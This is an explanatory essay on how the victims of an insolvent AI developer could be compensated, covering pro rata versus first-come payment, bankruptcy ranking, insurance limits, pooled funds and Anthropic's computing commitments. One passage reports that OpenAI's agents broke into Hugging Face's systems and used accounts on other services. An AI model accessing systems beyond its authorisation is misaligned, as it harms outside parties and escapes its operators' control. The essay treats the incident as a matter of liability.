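# Compensating Victims When an AI Developer Cannot Pay: Dividing the Money, Mandatory Insurance and Pooled Funds

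## What happens when a company owes its victims more than it has?

People harmed by a company's products or conduct can usually sue for compensation, which lawyers call damages. The company pays out of what it owns. If the damages come to more than that, some victims will not be paid in full, however strong their cases are, and somebody has to decide how to divide the money. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in the same position as shipowners or drug makers. They include frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

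No large AI developer has yet failed while owing compensation to many victims, so most of the evidence on how such a failure might go comes from general insolvency law, asbestos, oil spills, nuclear power and liability insurance. AI differs from all of these in ways that sometimes matter.

### What the company owes and what it owns

A company is a legal person separate from its owners. Under limited liability, shareholders can ordinarily lose only what they put into their shares. If a developer with $3 million owes $12 million, the victims cannot collect the remaining $9 million from the shareholders' houses and savings. The rule also protects a parent company that owns all the shares of a subsidiary, so a rich group can keep a risky business in a company with little money of its own. Courts rarely make exceptions, and do so mainly for fraud and for owners who never treated the company as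 separate from themselves. A director or employee who personally did wrong may also owe damages, but few individuals could pay for a mass accident.

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. A company can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. For example, a developer with a valuable data centre but no cash may be unable to pay this month's bills even though it owns more than it owes. After an accident, comparing debts with assets is also hard, because nobody knows for months or years how many claims will arrive or what the courts will award.

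A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, traces two failures to this condition. Victims absorb whatever part of the loss the company cannot cover, and the company has less financial reason to take care, since it cannot lose more than it has. Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. A developer with $3 million can pay a $1 million claim but is judgment-proof against a $12 million one.

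### Who else wants the money

A claimant is a person or organisation that seeks compensation for harm they say the developer caused, whether or not a court has ruled. Besides facing these claims, a failing company will probably owe money to banks, landlords, staff, suppliers and the tax authorities.

Some creditors are secured, which means they have a right to the value of particular assets before anyone else, as a mortgage lender does with a house. Say a bank has lent $10 million against a developer's computer chips, and the chips sell for $8 million. The bank takes the whole $8 million and claims the other $2 million as an unsecured creditor, one who is owed money but has no claim on any particular asset. Most victims are also unsecured creditors, as are suppliers such as the office caterer.

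The caterer, though, chose to deliver on credit and could have asked for cash. A bank that doubts a borrower can charge more interest, demand collateral or refuse the loan. But when an AI agent destroys someone's medical records, that person becomes a creditor without having had a chance to negotiate.

To collect, a claimant normally has to sue and prove that the developer is responsible and how large the loss is, unless the developer settles first. A claimant who wins a judgment for money becomes a judgment creditor. A company that has the money will usually pay. If it doesn't pay, the judgment creditor can ask the court to order the company's bank to hand over money from its account, or to send an officer to seize and sell equipment. In many places the creditor can also register the judgment against the company's land. Each creditor carries out this process, called enforcement, alone and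 for its own benefit, and nobody is responsible for protecting claimants who have not yet reached that stage.

Bankruptcy replaces these separate efforts with a single procedure. A court stops creditors from collecting individually and gathers the debtor's property into a bankruptcy estate. Secured creditors keep their claim on their collateral, and the rest goes to the other creditors by rank. Creditors of the same rank receive the same percentage of what they are owed.

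### Three claimants and $3 million

Suppose a small developer's AI system causes serious harm. The developer owes $2 million to an injured person, $6 million to a firm whose computers the system hacked, and $4 million to a hospital. Nobody disputes these amounts. The developer has no insurance, and its secured creditors have already taken their collateral. It has $3 million left to pay the three claims, which total $12 million.

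Under a first-come rule, claimants collect in full in the order they establish their claims, until the money runs out. If the injured person wins a judgment first and the firm second, the person gets the full $2 million, the firm gets the remaining $1 million, and the hospital gets nothing.

The other way is to pay pro rata, which means every claimant receives the same percentage of what they are owed. That percentage is the money available divided by the total claims. With $3 million available and $12 million in claims, it is 25%.

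| Claimant | Claim | Paid in order of judgment | Paid pro rata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured person | $2 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Hacked firm | $6 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Hospital | $4 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Total | $12 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Under either rule, the victims together receive $9 million less than they are owed. The rule only changes how they share that shortfall. Compared with payment in order of judgment, pro rata payment leaves the injured person $1.5 million worse off, the firm $0.5 million better off and the hospital $1 million better off.

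The hospital's claim is as valid as the injured person's and twice as large, but under the first-come rule the hospital gets nothing because its court document is dated later. Claimants who expect to be paid in order of date have a strong reason to sue, settle or seize assets before the others take all the money, a rush called the race to recover.

### Money from insurers and from other developers

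Victims may also be paid from a developer's liability insurance. In return for a premium, the insurer promises to pay damages the policyholder owes and usually the cost of defending the lawsuits. But policies exclude some kinds of harm, and they commonly set an aggregate limit, such as $5 million, which is the most the insurer pays for all claims together, however many there are. Under some policies, defence costs also come out of that amount. Claimants can therefore race for the insurance money just as they can for the developer's own assets.

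Adequate insurance may not be available for the largest losses. When the frontier developer Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic incident involving advanced AI could create losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning is poor evidence of how likely such an incident is, because companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It is somewhat better evidence that Anthropic does not assume insurance would cover the worst case.

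A pooled fund collects money from several developers to pay the victims of any one of them. Members can contribute in advance, or they can owe a retrospective premium, which falls due only after a loss. Friedman proposes something close to the second design. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, and the riskier ones would owe more. He models this on guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the obligations of a member that fails.

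### How much, for whom, and in what order

People arguing about compensation often treat three questions as one: how much money there is, who gets a share, and in what order and proportion. The invented example helps to separate them.

How much money is available is one of the three questions, and here the answer is $3 million. A bigger insurance policy or a pooled fund would raise that amount, and if it reached $12 million, the other two questions would matter much less. Below $12 million, extra money may not reach everyone. If victims are paid in order of judgment date, the hospital would get nothing even if the available money rose from $3 million to $8 million, because the person and the firm ahead of it have claims totaling $8 million.

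The example avoids the separate question of who shares the money by assuming exactly three claimants. In real accidents, the answer is rarely so clear. A fourth victim may discover only two years later that the same malfunction harmed her too. If the developer paid claims by date, nothing is left for her. The same is true if it paid pro rata, unless someone held money back for later victims, in which case the first three had to accept less than 25% at the start. There are also disputes over eligibility, such as whether a firm that lost only profits belongs in the same group as a person who lost the use of a hand.

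The next step is to decide the order in which victims are paid and the share each receives. First-come and pro rata are two possible rules, but there are many others, such as paying bodily injuries before business losses or paying small claims in full. Whoever is in charge of a limited fund normally sets out the choice in a distribution plan, which fixes who receives money, how much and when, and usually needs a court's approval.

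A proposal can do well on one of these questions and fail on another. Compulsory insurance brings in money, but it doesn't settle whether the hospital has to wait until the injured person has been paid. Pro rata division brings in no money, but it treats the three alike by paying each the same percentage of what they are owed.

### Why an AI developer might run short

The problem deserves serious attention for AI mainly because one model serves very many users. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes narrow models from foundation models. A narrow model does one job, such as driving a car or diagnosing diseases. A foundation model, the kind at the core of frontier AI systems, learns from a vast body of general data and is used across commercial, social, military and political life.

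A company can budget for accidents that happen one at a time and are mostly unrelated, because last year's claims are a fair guide to next year's. But a fault in a widely used AI model is present everywhere the model is used, so the claims may arrive together. They may also come from claimants with little in common, like the person, the firm and the hospital in the example.

The harm can also extend beyond the developer's customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, but OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from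 OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

An outsider in that position may have no contract with the developer, and so no earlier chance to ask for an insurance certificate. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a related warning from Anthropic's filing that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" as they come to act with less oversight.

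To illustrate how large the damages could be, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He thinks no AI firm is likely to be able to cover damages of that size by itself. Ramakrishnan similarly concludes that in some scenarios of misuse or malfunction, full compensation would make even the richest developers insolvent. Neither of Friedman's examples involved AI, so the figures show how much a disaster can cost but not how likely an AI system is to cause one.

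Harm also can't make a developer insolvent through damages unless the developer is legally liable for it. Under negligence law, a developer owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, so one that convinces a court it was careful may owe nothing, even after a disaster. In that case, the victims have no claim to the developer's money, and no method of dividing it will help them.

Even a rich developer can become insolvent if courts hold it liable for one very large loss. Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical company with $5 billion in assets that faces a possible $200 billion in damages. If damages reached that amount and all the company's assets went to the victims, they would recover 2.5 cents for each dollar of their loss. A small developer, such as the one with $3 million, can become insolvent through an ordinary loss the size of a bad factory fire or a serious medical injury.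 Small developers therefore seem more likely to fail first.

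## What would be left for the victims of an insolvent AI developer?

Much of what an insolvent AI developer leaves may be harder to sell than a failed shipping company's ships. The developer would leave some cash, model weights, data that it may have no right to pass on, and staff who can resign immediately. It would also leave long contracts, many of which require payments rather than bring in income. The amount victims receive would depend on how much the sale raises and how many other creditors share the proceeds.

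### What there is to sell

Cash is the easiest asset to divide. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity on 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays a report by Fortune. That figure includes unused bank credit lines as well as cash and short-term investments. Banks usually attach conditions to credit lines that let them refuse to lend to a borrower in serious trouble, and whatever the developer does borrow adds to its debts.

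The developer may not own its chips, which would otherwise probably be the next best asset to sell because other companies want them. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic failed, the new company would still own those chips, so Anthropic's creditors could not sell them.

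Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an alert from the American law firm Baker Donelson, lists several reasons why their value can collapse. US law commonly protects weights only as trade secrets, if at all, so the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company that dismissed its security staff to save money may struggle to prove that it did. Weights also lose value quickly as newer models appear. And if the developer built its product by adjusting another company's foundation model, the licence for that model may end when the product changes hands.

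After a disaster, the model on sale might be the one that caused the harm. US bankruptcy courts can often sell assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, which raises the price because the buyer need not take on the victims' lawsuits. But if the buyer runs the same model and it causes the same harm again, the new victims can sue the buyer.

Training data is even harder to sell. Developers license much of it from others, often on terms that forbid transfer. The rest may contain personal information. If selling that information would breach the debtor's own privacy policy, the bankruptcy trustee (the person who collects and sells the debtor's property) needs a court's approval and the involvement of an independent privacy ombudsman. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened over its customers' data, and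 the court eventually approved a sale to a nonprofit affiliated with the company's founder. Such a sale is possible, but it takes time, and some bidders will drop out.

Staff are not property, so a rival can hire the engineers without paying the creditors anything. The engineers' departure may also make the weights worth less to other buyers.

Contracts with customers have value only if the customers stay. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest clients could cut their spending or leave, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Contracts that give the developer access to someone else's model or data may be hard to sell, because the trustee generally cannot transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence without the licensor's consent. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal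 appeals region that includes California, a bankrupt company cannot even keep such a licence for its own use unless the licensor agrees. The licensor can therefore charge heavily for its consent.

Baker Donelson also notes that specialist buyers now look for these distressed assets, which may therefore still sell for something. All of this is lawyers' prediction, because no large developer's weights have yet been sold in bankruptcy.

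### Share value before a disaster and sale value after it

Readers may find it odd to worry that a company as valuable as Anthropic could become insolvent. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The next day the shares opened at $111.50, and the valuation rose to around $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

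Anthropic received money only for the new shares it sold, so the IPO did not make it half a trillion dollars richer. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and the company receives nothing when investors trade shares with one another. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the number of new shares at about 956 million, which at $83 each comes to roughly $79 billion before fees.

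Victims can't count on an AI developer's valuation to cover a loss large enough to destroy that valuation. Investors pay for shares because they expect future profits, and a disaster would immediately change that expectation. Customers might leave, a regulator might order the developer to switch the model off, and the victims' claims would rank ahead of the shareholders'. If those claims exceeded everything the company owned, its shares would be worth almost nothing.

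For smaller losses the valuation does matter, because a company that investors still believe in can sell new shares and pay its victims with the proceeds. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors who had sued it for downloading pirated copies of their books. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books and was roughly a third of the company's revenue for the year. Anthropic was losing money on its operations, but it had raised $13 billion from investors in the same month as the settlement.

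Anthropic could have owed much more if the case had gone to trial. US copyright law allows a court to award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed. At that rate, the same books would have cost more than $70 billion, far more than Anthropic had raised. It could pay the settlement, but it might not have been able to pay the maximum award. Claimants who know this have some reason to settle for less.

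Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a facial recognition service for the police. People whose faces were in the database brought a class action under an Illinois biometric privacy law and other laws. Clearview did not have the cash for an ordinary settlement, and further litigation would probably have bankrupted it, so the two sides agreed to give the class a stake equal to 23% of the company. The stake was worth about $51.75 million, based on a valuation of $225 million in January 2024.

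The class gets money if Clearview goes public or is sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed representative can sell the class's stake or ask for 17% of the company's revenue over a fixed period. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that the settlement did not stop Clearview's conduct and that the class might never receive any money. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, of the federal court in Chicago, approved the settlement anyway in March 2025.

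The Clearview settlement was probably better for the plaintiffs than a claim on an empty bankruptcy estate. But it made their compensation depend on the success of the company they said had violated their privacy. They also gave up a creditor's claim for something close to a shareholder's, and shareholders are paid last if the company fails.

### Who comes before the victims

An American company that closes for good usually goes through Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, under which a trustee sells its assets and pays creditors in a fixed order.

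Secured lenders are paid first, and their security may cover more than the developer's chips. Baker Donelson advises lenders to check that it also covers the model weights and data. If a developer has pledged all its assets, there may be nothing left for victims or other creditors.

The costs of the bankruptcy case come next. These include fees for the trustee and lawyers, and the cost of preserving whatever is still for sale, which for an AI developer would mean guarding the model weights and perhaps keeping some servers running. *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026), a comparison of insolvency laws around the world, explains that without this priority, professionals and suppliers might refuse to work for a bankrupt company. If the company tries a rescue first, it may also need new loans, and American courts can rank the new lenders ahead of old ones.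 A failed rescue can therefore leave the victims with less than an immediate sale would have.

Debts to which Congress has given priority come next. For a company, these are mainly recent wages, up to a low limit for each employee, and many taxes. Congress also gave priority to one group of injury victims, people whom the debtor killed or hurt by driving drunk, but not to people harmed by a defective product or an AI system.

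Most victims therefore belong to the next group, ordinary unsecured creditors. They share the remaining money, in proportion to their claims, with suppliers, landlords and lenders whose collateral sold for less than they were owed. In Chapter 7, punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant, are paid only after ordinary unsecured claims have been paid in full, so victims are unlikely to receive them. Shareholders are paid last and usually get nothing.

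Suppose the small developer from the earlier example, with $3 million and three victims owed $12 million, also has the chips that sold for $8 million and the $10 million bank loan against them. The bank is then an unsecured creditor for the remaining $2 million. If the case costs $400,000 and wages and taxes take another $200,000, $2.4 million is left for $14 million of unsecured claims, or about 17 cents on the dollar. With no other creditors and no costs, the victims would have received 25 cents.

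### What cancelled computing contracts do to the victims' share

The example leaves out the developer's largest supplier, which provides its computing power. AI companies commonly reserve computing power years ahead, and a company that is closing down no longer needs it. Bankruptcy law lets the trustee reject such a contract, or refuse to perform the rest of it. The supplier can then claim damages as an unsecured creditor.

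Suppose the supplier's claim is $10 million. The unsecured claims now total $24 million, but the money available is still $2.4 million, so everyone receives 10 cents on the dollar. The supplier suffered a real loss and did nothing wrong, but its claim reduces the three victims' combined payment from about $2.1 million to $1.2 million, a drop of over 40%.

At a frontier developer, such claims could be very large. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, describes a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. According to the draft, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and about 80% of this either could not be cancelled or was owed whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

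The individual contracts support this. Anthropic had committed at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, and had about $161.2 billion of largely non-cancellable equipment leases related to Broadcom. Those four total $413.7 billion, or 80% of the $518 billion. Most of the rest was a commitment of up to $84.5 billion for computing from Elon Musk's xAI, largely cancellable on 90 days' notice. The contracts with the three cloud companies run for seven to ten years, so the Korea Times must be mistaken in describing the $518 billion as spending for the coming year.

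The public filings have since replaced the draft and show larger totals. Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments on 2 November 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Eight days later the figure was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half falls due by 2030 and much of the rest by 2045. Observer warns against comparing the new total directly with the old one because the new total covers a longer period. Assuming that 80% of the larger sum is fixed would also be a guess.

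Suppliers could not necessarily claim $900 billion if Anthropic failed. A commitment to buy computing in 2035 is not a debt today, and damages for a broken contract normally cover what the supplier loses by the breach. If a supplier loses a $10 million contract but saves $3 million on electricity and sells the capacity to another customer for $4 million, its loss is $3 million.

Some suppliers may be able to claim more than that. Anthropic said of its agreement with Google, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." A supplier with a term like this can argue that the customer could choose between using the capacity and paying for it unused, so the payment is the agreed price and should not be reduced if the supplier resells the capacity. American courts have accepted similar arguments in disputes over natural gas. Whether they would do so for computing depends on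 the contract's wording and the governing state law.

Bankruptcy law also limits a few kinds of claim. When a tenant rejects a lease of land or buildings, the landlord's claim for future rent cannot exceed one year's rent or 15% of the rent for the remaining term, whichever is greater, and the 15% cannot cover more than three years. This limit would probably apply to a landlord who had let a data centre to the developer. It does not apply to leased chips or cloud services, which make up most of the commitments in the draft prospectus.

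Leased chips go back to their owner, which can sell them. The lower the price, the more the owner then claims from the developer. UA.News reported that Broadcom has promised the lenders in the $63 billion deal to cover part of any shortfall, up to about $43 billion. But a guarantor that pays someone else's debt can ordinarily claim the money from the debtor, so the promise protects the lenders more than the victims. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA warned that the chips in this deal, which Broadcom makes to Google's design, are harder to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers use them. If an AI disaster reduced demand for chips generally, the shortfall would grow just when the victims were making their claims.

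For example, if suppliers could prove losses of $100 billion, about a quarter of the $413.7 billion, and victims also had claims of $100 billion, the victims would receive half of whatever money reached the unsecured creditors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also investors in Anthropic, and they would rank behind the victims as shareholders but equally with them as suppliers.

The contracts can also cause the insolvency. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers had delivered everything. That was more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate, which is still less than the estimated cost. Anthropic is relying on growth to cover the difference,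 which may well be a sound plan in ordinary times. But if a disaster drove customers away, Anthropic would still owe these payments as its revenue fell, and damages much smaller than its cash could be enough to make it insolvent.

One AI company has already failed owing large computing bills, although it was far smaller and had not caused a mass accident. Builder.ai, a London start-up that investors had valued at more than $1 billion, sold AI-assisted app development. According to press reports in May 2025, the lender Viola Credit took $37 million from its accounts, leaving about $5 million. The company owed Amazon roughly $85 million and Microsoft $30 million for cloud services. Its parent entered Chapter 7 liquidation in Delaware in June. Even if Amazon and Microsoft had received the whole $5 million, they would have recovered less than 5 cents on the dollar.

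Baker Donelson points out that the Builder.ai case was mostly about allegations of fraud and exaggerated AI abilities, so it did little to settle how courts should treat weights, data and licences. It is better evidence about who is owed money and who gets paid first. A lender took most of the cash before the bankruptcy began, and the biggest unpaid bills reported in the press were for computing.

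### Should victims be paid before lenders?

Legislators could change the order in which creditors are paid. American law professors have argued since at least the 1980s that people injured by a company should be paid before its lenders. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez summarise the debate.

David Leebron argued in 1991 that tort victims, people with a legal claim for a wrongful injury or loss, should be paid before secured lenders. Otherwise, he observed, a company and its bank can shift the risk of accidents onto strangers. The company offers its assets as collateral, the bank charges less interest because it will be paid first, and the people who later get hurt find the assets gone. Lynn LoPucki made a similar argument in 1994.

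Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried added in 1996 that the arrangement can make society as a whole worse off, because it makes a judgment-proof company more tempted to skimp on precautions. The company's lender might otherwise restrain it, but a lender with good collateral tends to watch the collateral and worry less about how the company behaves. Bebchuk and Fried preferred partial priority, which would give secured lenders only part of their current advantage.

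The table below uses the example to compare the results. In each row, the costs, wages and taxes are still paid first, which leaves $10.4 million for everyone else.

| Order of payment | Victims (owed $12 million) | Bank (owed $10 million) | Computing supplier (owed $10 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present US order | $1.2 million | $8.2 million | $1 million |
| Victims ahead of other unsecured creditors | $2.4 million | $8 million | $0 |
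| Victims ahead of the bank as well | $10.4 million | $0 | $0 |

Ranking the victims above other unsecured creditors doubles what they receive, but only to 20 cents on the dollar, because the bank has a claim on the chips, which make up most of the value. The victims come close to being paid in full only under the last rule.

Few countries have gone even as far as the middle row. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez found that most insolvency systems treat tort claims as ordinary unsecured debts, though they name Spain as one country that gives tort victims priority. Some countries do more for employees, another vulnerable group. France, India and Brazil rank unpaid wages ahead of secured lenders, so there is precedent for paying another creditor before a bank. The United States gives tort victims little priority but awards them much more than other countries do. This has a somewhat similar effect,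 because a larger claim brings a larger share of the money when every creditor receives the same percentage of what they are owed.

The usual objection is that a lender that might lose its collateral to accident victims will charge higher interest, ask for more security or decline to lend. There is some evidence for this from France. Secured lenders fare worse in bankruptcy there than in Germany or Britain, and Sergei Davydenko and Julian Franks found that French banks demand more collateral at the outset. In reply to Bebchuk and Fried, Steven Schwarcz argued that new secured loans give a company cash, which makes it less likely to go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid.

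However, the reform is partly meant to make borrowing more expensive. A developer that is likely to hurt people and cannot pay for the harm can borrow cheaply today partly because the victims carry the risk. But a lender may not be able to work out the right interest rate. A bank can estimate unpaid wages from the payroll, but it has much less information about what an AI disaster might cost. It might charge careful and careless developers the same higher rate, which would do little to encourage safety.

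Lenders could also avoid the new rule by having a separate company own the chips and lease them to the developer. The chips would then be outside the bankruptcy estate. In the example, the victims could take only the $2.4 million left from the other assets, instead of $10.4 million, even if they were first in the queue. Anthropic's $63 billion deal already has roughly this form. Its purpose is to finance equipment, and there is no sign that anyone designed it to keep chips away from victims, but it would have that effect.

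An American court can treat a lease as a loan if the developer is certain to end up owning the chips for a token payment. A genuine lease would still stand. Legislators could make those chips available to victims only by holding their owner liable for harm the developer caused, which goes much further than changing the order of payment.

Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would generally keep secured lenders first. They would consider an exception where a company may injure people and has no duty to insure, but they regard giving victims priority as second-best and would prefer compulsory insurance with adequate cover. Their advice on AI developers therefore depends on whether such insurance is available. Priority would give victims a larger share of the developer's existing assets, but it cannot increase those assets.

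### Making shareholders pay more than they invested

In 1991, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed ending limited liability for torts. Each shareholder would owe part of the unpaid damages, in proportion to their shares. If the victims in the example had received $1.2 million of their $12 million, an investor with 1% of the shares would owe them $108,000, even if the shares had cost much less. Banks and suppliers, who chose to deal with the company, could still collect only from the company.

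This rule would raise far more money than priority could, at least where the shareholders are rich. Anthropic's investors include Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and each of its seven founders expected to keep shares worth over $18 billion, according to Business Today. The founders' shares would lose most of their value in a disaster that ruined the company, but the cloud companies have large businesses of their own. A developer would also find it hard to avoid the rule by moving a risky project into a subsidiary with little money, because the parent, as the subsidiary's shareholder, would owe the damages.

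Collecting from shareholders would be hard. A listed company can have millions of them, many abroad or holding shares through funds, and a claimant would have to pursue each for a small sum. Investors with a lot to lose might sell to people or shell companies that courts could not easily reach. The proposal would also charge pension savers who had no idea how the developer tested its models. A parent company or a controlling founder is easier to find and more likely to have had some say in how much risk the developer took.

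## Should the first claimants to win judgment be paid first?

Outside bankruptcy, claimants who win judgment first can usually collect first if they quickly turn the judgment into a right to some of the debtor's property.

### How a judgment becomes a right to property

A judgment establishes how much the developer owes, but it gives the claimant no right to any particular asset. To get that right, the claimant must take a further step that creates a lien, which is a right to be paid from particular property ahead of people who acquire rights in it later. A mortgage is also a lien, but one the borrower agrees to.

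California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, gives judgment creditors several ways to create a lien, and its Code of Civil Procedure sets out the main ones.

| Step the creditor takes | What the lien covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Records a summary of the judgment with a county recorder | The debtor's land in that county, including land it buys later | 10 years from the judgment, renewable |
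| Files a notice with the Secretary of State | Mainly equipment and inventory in California | 5 years, renewable |
| Has the sheriff seize property under a court's writ | Whatever the sheriff seizes, including bank deposits | 2 years from the writ |
| Serves an order to answer questions about assets in court | The debtor's personal property, meaning everything except land | 1 year |

When two creditors have liens on the same property, the earlier lien is normally paid first, and a creditor may not get a lien until long after winning judgment. Suppose the $3 million in the earlier example is a building. The injured person wins her $2 million judgment in March but does not record it until July. The hacked firm wins $6 million in May and records its judgment the same day. The firm takes the whole $3 million and the injured person gets nothing, although she won first. A claimant who wins last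 can also collect by finding a bank account that the others missed.

Some suppliers can gain priority over the victims, as secured lenders do. California courts can let a creditor tie up a defendant's property before trial, a procedure called attachment. With few exceptions, it is available only for business debts that arise from a contract and have a readily calculable amount. An unpaid cloud provider can meet that test, but a person injured by an AI system ordinarily cannot use attachment unless the developer comes from another state and has not registered to do business in California.

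Bankruptcy puts a stop to all this and can cancel some recent liens and payments.

### The race as a game

In a hypothetical example, a failing developer owes two claimants $4 million each. Its assets would fetch $4 million in an orderly sale, but only $3 million if creditors seized and auctioned them piece by piece. Racing to win judgment first costs a claimant $0.2 million in legal fees.

If both claimants wait for an orderly sale, they share 4 and get 2 each. If only one races, that claimant takes all 3, pays 0.2 for racing and keeps 2.8, while the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of taking the 3, which is worth 1.5 on average. Each also pays 0.2, leaving an average of 1.3.

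| | Second claimant waits | Second claimant races |
|---|---|---|
| **First claimant waits** | 2 each | First gets 0, second gets 2.8 |
| **First claimant races** | First gets 2.8, second gets 0 | 1.3 each on average |

If the second claimant waits, the first gets 2.8 by racing and 2 by waiting. If the second races, the first gets an average of 1.3 by racing and nothing by waiting. Racing is better for the first claimant in both cases, and the second faces the same choice. So both race and get an average of 1.3 each, although each would have had 2 if both had waited. Together they lose 1.4, of which 1 comes from the bad sale and 0.4 from the legal fees. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

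The result depends on what the developer owns. If its only asset is cash or an insurance policy, seizing that asset destroys no value. A claimant who races alone then gets 3.8, which makes racing even more tempting, but if both race, they lose only the 0.4 in fees. A race for insurance money is therefore mostly a problem of fairness.

A working AI business is at the other extreme. A sheriff who removes the servers also stops the service that brings in revenue, and the engineers may leave. Suppose the piecemeal sale would fetch only 2. A claimant who raced alone would get 1.8, less than the 2 from waiting, so a claimant who trusted the other to wait would wait too. But a claimant who expected the other to race would still race, because 0.8 is better than nothing. Two claimants might trust each other or sign an agreement to share. A hundred strangers would find that much harder, and people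 who don't yet know that the developer harmed them can't sign anything.

The American law professor Thomas Jackson based his account of bankruptcy on this problem, in a 1982 article and in his book *The Logic and Limits of Bankruptcy Law* (1986). He compared creditors to people fishing in the same lake. Each gains by catching more fish today, but if everyone does so there will soon be none left. Economists call this a common-pool problem. Jackson argued that if creditors could all meet in advance, they would agree to a compulsory collective procedure, and that bankruptcy law supplies that procedure.

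Accident victims never get to negotiate, but the reasoning still applies to them. In the first version of the game, a claimant who doesn't know whether she will be fast or slow does better with a guaranteed 2 than with an average of 1.3. Jackson's account gives a good reason to stop the race but much less help with how to divide the money afterwards. Elizabeth Warren, then also a law professor, objected in 1987 that bankruptcy law must decide who bears the losses as well as preserve the assets.

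### The Lloyd's litigation and the English rule

In the 1990s, English judges had to choose between first-come and pro rata payment. Members of the Lloyd's of London insurance market, known as "Names", backed its policies with their own money. After disastrous losses, many Names sued the agents who handled their underwriting, alleging that the agents had negligently exposed them to unacceptable risks. The agents had liability insurance, but clearly too little to cover all the claims, and some agents were likely to become insolvent.

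The story appears in *Third Parties (Rights Against Insurers) Act 1930*, a consultation paper completed in 1997 by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, two official law-reform bodies. The 1930 Act lets people harmed by an insolvent policyholder claim directly from the insurer, ahead of the policyholder's other creditors. The Act does not set out how several victims should share a policy that is too small to cover all their claims.

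The insurers asked the courts to settle the question. In the first ruling, *Cox v Bankside Members Agency Ltd* (1995), the Queen's Bench Division held that insurers should pay claimants in the order they established both the agent's liability and its amount, whether by judgment, arbitration or settlement. The next month the same judge, Mr Justice Phillips, ordered interim payments of £230 million to Names who had already won.

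The slower Names lost their appeal in *Cox v Bankside Members Agency Ltd and Others* (Court of Appeal, 1995). Lord Justice Saville reasoned from the insurance contract that an insurer has no duty to pay until a claimant has established a claim. Each established claim uses up some of the cover, and once the cover runs out, later claimants have no right to payment under the policy.

The slower Names had also asked the court to backdate every judgment to the day of the first one, so that all the winners would rank equally. Their complaint was reasonable, because the court itself had chosen which cases to hear first to cope with the mass of lawsuits. Saville replied that a court cannot hear every case at once, so any timetable would have put some claimants behind others.

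Sir Thomas Bingham, who presided, thought backdating was the Names' most promising argument but rejected it too. It would have required someone to hold the money for years, sort out claims against many agents with different policies for different years, and pay the expenses from the insurance money, without any statute authorising this.

A slow claimant could therefore be worse off than if Parliament had never passed the 1930 Act. Under the older law, the insurance money went into the insolvent policyholder's general assets, and every creditor received a small percentage. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noticed this but reached no view in 1997 on whether to change the rule.

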